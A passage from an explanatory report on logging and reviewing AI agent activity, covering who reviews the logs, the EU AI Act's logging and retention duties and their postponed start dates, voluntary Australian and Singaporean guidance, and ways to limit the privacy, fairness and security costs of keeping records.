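| Independent auditors | They can report on the boss | They usually see only a sample, often months later |
| Affected people | They often know that the stated reason is false | They may not notice harm that is spread among many people |
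| The public | Outsiders can find patterns that nobody inside looked for | Publication can expose private data and help criminals |

Notifying affected people suits the address lookup especially well, because the former partner could recognise a false reason at once, while a reviewer might need an hour to establish that it was false. In Milwaukee, the police investigated only after a target complained.

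But notifying customers creates work. If the telephone company's agents opened 10,000 accounts a day and one customer in 50 called to ask why, the company would get 200 extra calls a day. It could reduce these by sending notices only for lookups without an open ticket and letting customers check the rest in an online history of who had opened their account. It might also have to delay some notices, for example when staff are investigating a customer for fraud.

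A company could let outsiders judge its reviews without publishing individual entries, by reporting how many sessions it reviewed, how many breaches it confirmed and what penalties followed. A report of a million sessions and no reviews would be informative, but employees would also learn from it that they had little to fear.

Internal reviewers are the only readers listed in the table who can routinely act within hours, so most organisations will need them. An independent auditor can then check their work. The auditor should choose which cases to examine and include some that the internal reviewers closed without action, since a reviewer protecting the boss would close cases that way.

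### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, those logs must help people identify risks and major changes to the system, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let the organisation using the system monitor how it operates.

The EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a log format, as Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains. The Act sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result.

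*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together. It points out that many serious failures come from how people delegate work and oversee it, which such logs can miss. This is one reading of the law, and Article 12 doesn't mention delegation.

Article 19 requires the provider that develops a high-risk system to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other laws, especially those on data protection, can change the period. Six months would have been too short in Milwaukee, where the department learned of the allegation more than six months after the officer's last search.

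The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. For uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. These uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

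Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that a system already on the market when the duties start is exempt unless its design changes significantly. If the system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. A police force could therefore use an older agent for several years before the Act required it to keep logs.

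Many agents will not fall under these rules. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. It also finds that malicious misuse gets relatively little attention in the Act, though a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models demands much more.

The software that reviews the records could be high-risk even if the agent isn't, because Annex III covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of workers. So the telephone company might have no duty under the Act to log its customer service agent, but several duties for the software that reviews the log. The Commission's guidelines on the categories were still in draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so how it will interpret them isn't settled.

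Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not expressly require anyone to review logs for misuse. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a system's operation based on the provider's instructions for use. If those instructions called for weekly log checks, the deployer would probably have to make them. But the monitoring duty is mainly meant to catch dangerous systems rather than dangerous users. Article 21 allows authorities to obtain logs from a provider if they give reasons, but doesn't require them to do so.

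The Act goes further for police who use AI to identify people from recorded footage. They must document every use in the police file and show those records to market regulators and data-protection authorities on request. They must also send those authorities annual reports, which can leave out sensitive operational data.

Official guidance on agents is broader than the Act but voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend logging by default, a unified audit log of exchanges between agents, and tool logs that people can read. TechInformed reports that they also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* reports that Singapore published a non-binding framework for agents in January 2026. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* reports that the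 framework recommends regular audits and real-time monitoring. It therefore comes closer than the Act to recommending routine review.

Rules for periodic checks may not be enough. Kolt (2026) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that conventional monitoring and enforcement may fail because agents work so quickly and on such a large scale, and because people can't interpret their decisions. This objection applies more strongly to human review than to automated checks of simple rules, which can keep pace with an agent.

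### Limiting the costs of review

Every false alert can expose an innocent person's conversation to a stranger. In the provider's example, the second filter cuts the honest sessions that people read from 9,999 a day to 200, so it protects privacy as well as saving money. Random sampling of 1% of sessions would expose about as many honest ones as the detector does without the second filter. The company can limit this exposure by keeping the instructions encrypted until the other fields show signs of a breach.

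Recording can also discourage lawful questions, as it may have discouraged people from reading about terrorism on Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks. An employer could offer a separate assistant that keeps no individual record, for questions about topics like illness or union membership. If the assistant had no access to customer data or other company systems, nobody could use it to look up an address. Someone could still use it to draft a threatening message, so the employer would accept a small risk in exchange for more privacy.

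Workers need protection from false accusations, especially when most alerts are wrong. An employee should be able to see his record, respond before the company imposes a penalty, and appeal to someone who wasn't involved in the decision. If the reviewing software is high-risk, Article 26 will require the employer to inform workers and their representatives before using it.

The employer may also want to use the records for other purposes. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work* describes how police cameras, introduced partly for accountability, are increasingly used to investigate the public. An employer could similarly start using agent records to rank staff by output. It could prevent this by agreeing on permitted uses with staff representatives and giving reviewers software that can't produce such rankings. An auditor could check who had opened the records and why.

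Finally, someone may steal the log. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agent systems bring together prompts, company data and secret keys, which makes them attractive to attackers. The recorder should remove passwords and keys before it stores anything, but the instructions may still be sensitive. If the provider kept the full text of a million sessions a day for six months, a thief could take the text of about 183 million sessions.

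Deleting the text of unflagged sessions after 30 days would reduce that to about 30 million, plus the flagged ones. The provider could keep the basic fields, such as the login, the action and the time, for two years in case of a late complaint. An investigator would know who had looked up an address a year earlier, but not what that person had told the agent. This option is mainly for agents that aren't high-risk, because the AI Act will normally require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months.
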